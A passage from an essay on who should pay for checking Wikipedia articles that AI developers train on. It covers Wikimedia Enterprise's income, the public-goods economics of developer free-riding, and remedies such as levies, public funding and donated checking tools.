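Wikimedia Enterprise's latest annual report covers the year to June 2025, before the January announcement. Enterprise's income rose to $8.3 million from $3.4 million the year before, which was 4% of the foundation's income and equal to a little over 4% of its spending. After expenses of $4.4 million, Enterprise made a profit of $3.9 million, which repaid the losses from its early years. It had 13 commercial customers, including some on trial and some that contributed in kind instead of paying.

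None of the money goes directly to checking. The report lists hosting, software, customer support, staff, contractors and overheads, but no payments to anyone who compares articles with their sources. The profit supports the foundation's general work, including tools for volunteers, so checkers may benefit indirectly. That support can shrink, and in June 2026 The Signpost reported that the foundation's Community Tech team, which developed such tools, had disbanded.

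At $30 an hour, last year's profit would have paid for about 128,000 hours of checking. The foundation has reasons not to spend it this way. Volunteers might resent paid colleagues or leave the dull work to them, and the foundation has traditionally left decisions about article content to the community. It could avoid some of this conflict by paying for access to books and journals, or by giving grants to libraries whose staff check articles on subjects they know.

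### Why each developer can wait

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and nobody can easily exclude those who haven't paid. A checked article under a free licence fits this description. If one AI company pays a librarian to correct the opening year of Arlow Bridge, every other company can copy the correction the same day.

Let *c* be the yearly cost of checking, *b* its value to each developer and *n* the number of developers. Together they gain from checking if

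n × b > c,

but one developer gains from paying alone only if b > c. Suppose that checking all new English articles costs $5.6 million a year and is worth $1 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $4.4 million. A developer who paid alone would lose $4.6 million. If all ten agreed to pay $560,000 each, any of them could save that amount by dropping out, as long as the other nine kept the work going.

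Competition makes this worse, because a developer that pays also improves its rivals' models. Developers also have a reason to wait, because nobody has measured how much checked reference text improves a model, and *b* could be $10 million or close to zero. A company that valued the checking at more than $5.6 million would pay for all of it even if the others contributed nothing, but it would first need some evidence that it was worth that much.

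Companies pay Enterprise because it can withhold fast, reliable delivery from anyone without a contract. Enterprise can't withhold the text itself, so companies pay for delivery and leave the checking to volunteers.

A community could sell early access to its marks, for example by giving the list of checked revisions only to paying developers for six months and then publishing it. Next already keeps most of its list of AI-generated sites secret, though for a different reason. But readers and small developers would have to do without the marks until then, and volunteers may not want to spend their free time making a product for a company like Amazon.

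Copyright gives the foundation little leverage over training either. In October 2026 it submitted a brief in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft (Wright, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). According to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026), the foundation accepts that training on copied pages is fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but argues that chatbots that fetch pages to answer a question must comply with the pages' licences, which for Wikipedia mainly means giving credit. When Rijo wrote in early November, the judge had not decided whether to accept the brief. A win could bring back some readers, and with them some editors and donors, but it would not require developers to pay for checking the text they train on.

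### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Who pays | Can a developer avoid paying? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Companies that want fast delivery | Yes, by using free copies | Pays for checking only if the foundation chooses to spend the profit on it |
| Levy on AI companies | All companies above some size | No | Needs a law and a fair way to divide the money |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Yes | Governments may cut it or want influence |
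| Duties on AI providers | Providers and their customers | No, if regulators enforce them | So far they cover marking AI text, not checking it |
| Tools in kind | The company that gives them | Yes | Somebody still has to read the sources |

The main objection to paid access is that it privatizes a shared resource. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) write that the Enterprise deals look "uncomfortably close to enclosure", in which landowners in early modern Europe took common land for private use. Volunteers gave their work to everyone, and AI companies now turn it into private products. The foundation may also come to depend on a few large customers, who could influence its decisions by threatening to leave.

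Enterprise replies that it only stops donors from subsidising large companies. The comparison with enclosure is weak on this point, because the articles remain free to read and copy, and anyone can still use the dumps and a free tier of the service. Enterprise's income was almost twice its expenses, so "cost recovery" isn't quite accurate. The term is more plausible if the costs include the crawlers' load on the foundation's other servers, which Enterprise's accounts leave out.

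Khattar and Kostakis accept that charging heavy commercial users is fair. They think payment becomes enclosure through secrecy, dependence on a few companies and a lack of community oversight. Secrecy is the most justified complaint today, because the foundation hasn't published the terms and lets customers remain anonymous. Dependence is a smaller problem so far, since the foundation would lose 4% of its income if every customer left. Its policy caps Enterprise's share of income at 30%, but at that level a customer that provided half of Enterprise's revenue would account for 15% of the foundation's income. Khattar and Kostakis therefore propose a separate cap on any one company's or industry's share.

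They also want large users to pay a "commons levy", and would reserve some licensing income for small language editions and support for contributors. A charge based on traffic would miss much of the use in training, since a developer can download one dump and train on it for years. A levy on AI companies' revenue would cover that use and prevent companies from leaving others to pay. Legislators would then have to decide how to divide the money among Wikipedia, newspapers, archives and other sources, each of which would have a reason to exaggerate its contribution.

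Public funding suits a public good in principle. Khattar and Kostakis hope that recognising projects such as Wikipedia as digital infrastructure will attract money from governments and international organisations, and the foundation joined the Digital Public Goods Alliance in May 2026. But Khattar and Kostakis's warning about donations applies to grants too. OpenSSL, a security program that much of the internet relied on, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when engineers found a disastrous flaw in it in 2014. Emergency money followed, but only in short bursts. An encyclopedia also has reason to be cautious because a government that pays for checking may want a say in which articles about it need correction.

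The EU's marking rule already makes AI providers pay for marking and makes suspicious text easier to find, but volunteers still have to read that text. A stronger rule could require providers to contribute to the clean-up when their watermarks turn up in a reference work. That would be hard to administer, and it would reward providers whose watermarks fail.

Tarkowski and Valdelli consider money only a first step. They divide uses of shared knowledge into extractive (returning nothing), reciprocal (such as Enterprise) and generative (producing something that is itself open). They want any AI system that relies heavily on Wikimedia to give credit, disclose how it uses the material and contribute something back. By 2030 they would also like Wikimedia and its partners to run their own public AI services that lead readers back to Wikipedia. These services could restore some of the contact with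 readers that chatbots have taken away, but they would be expensive and would compete for users with some of the richest companies in the world.

Their most practical suggestion for checking is for AI companies to tell Wikipedia which subjects people ask about, which answers users rate badly and where a model's answers contradict its sources. This would cost the companies very little and let volunteers start with the errors that reach the most people. Companies could also donate computing time to run models that compare footnotes with sources. In the earlier example of such a tool, volunteers had to open 135 sources instead of 1,000. At ten minutes per source, that would save about 144 hours.

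A person would still make the final decision. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that AI's fabrications had become less common but were still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Volunteers can also come to depend on donated tools, which a company can later withdraw or start charging for. The foundation could avoid this by running open-source models itself, but donors would then pay for the computers.
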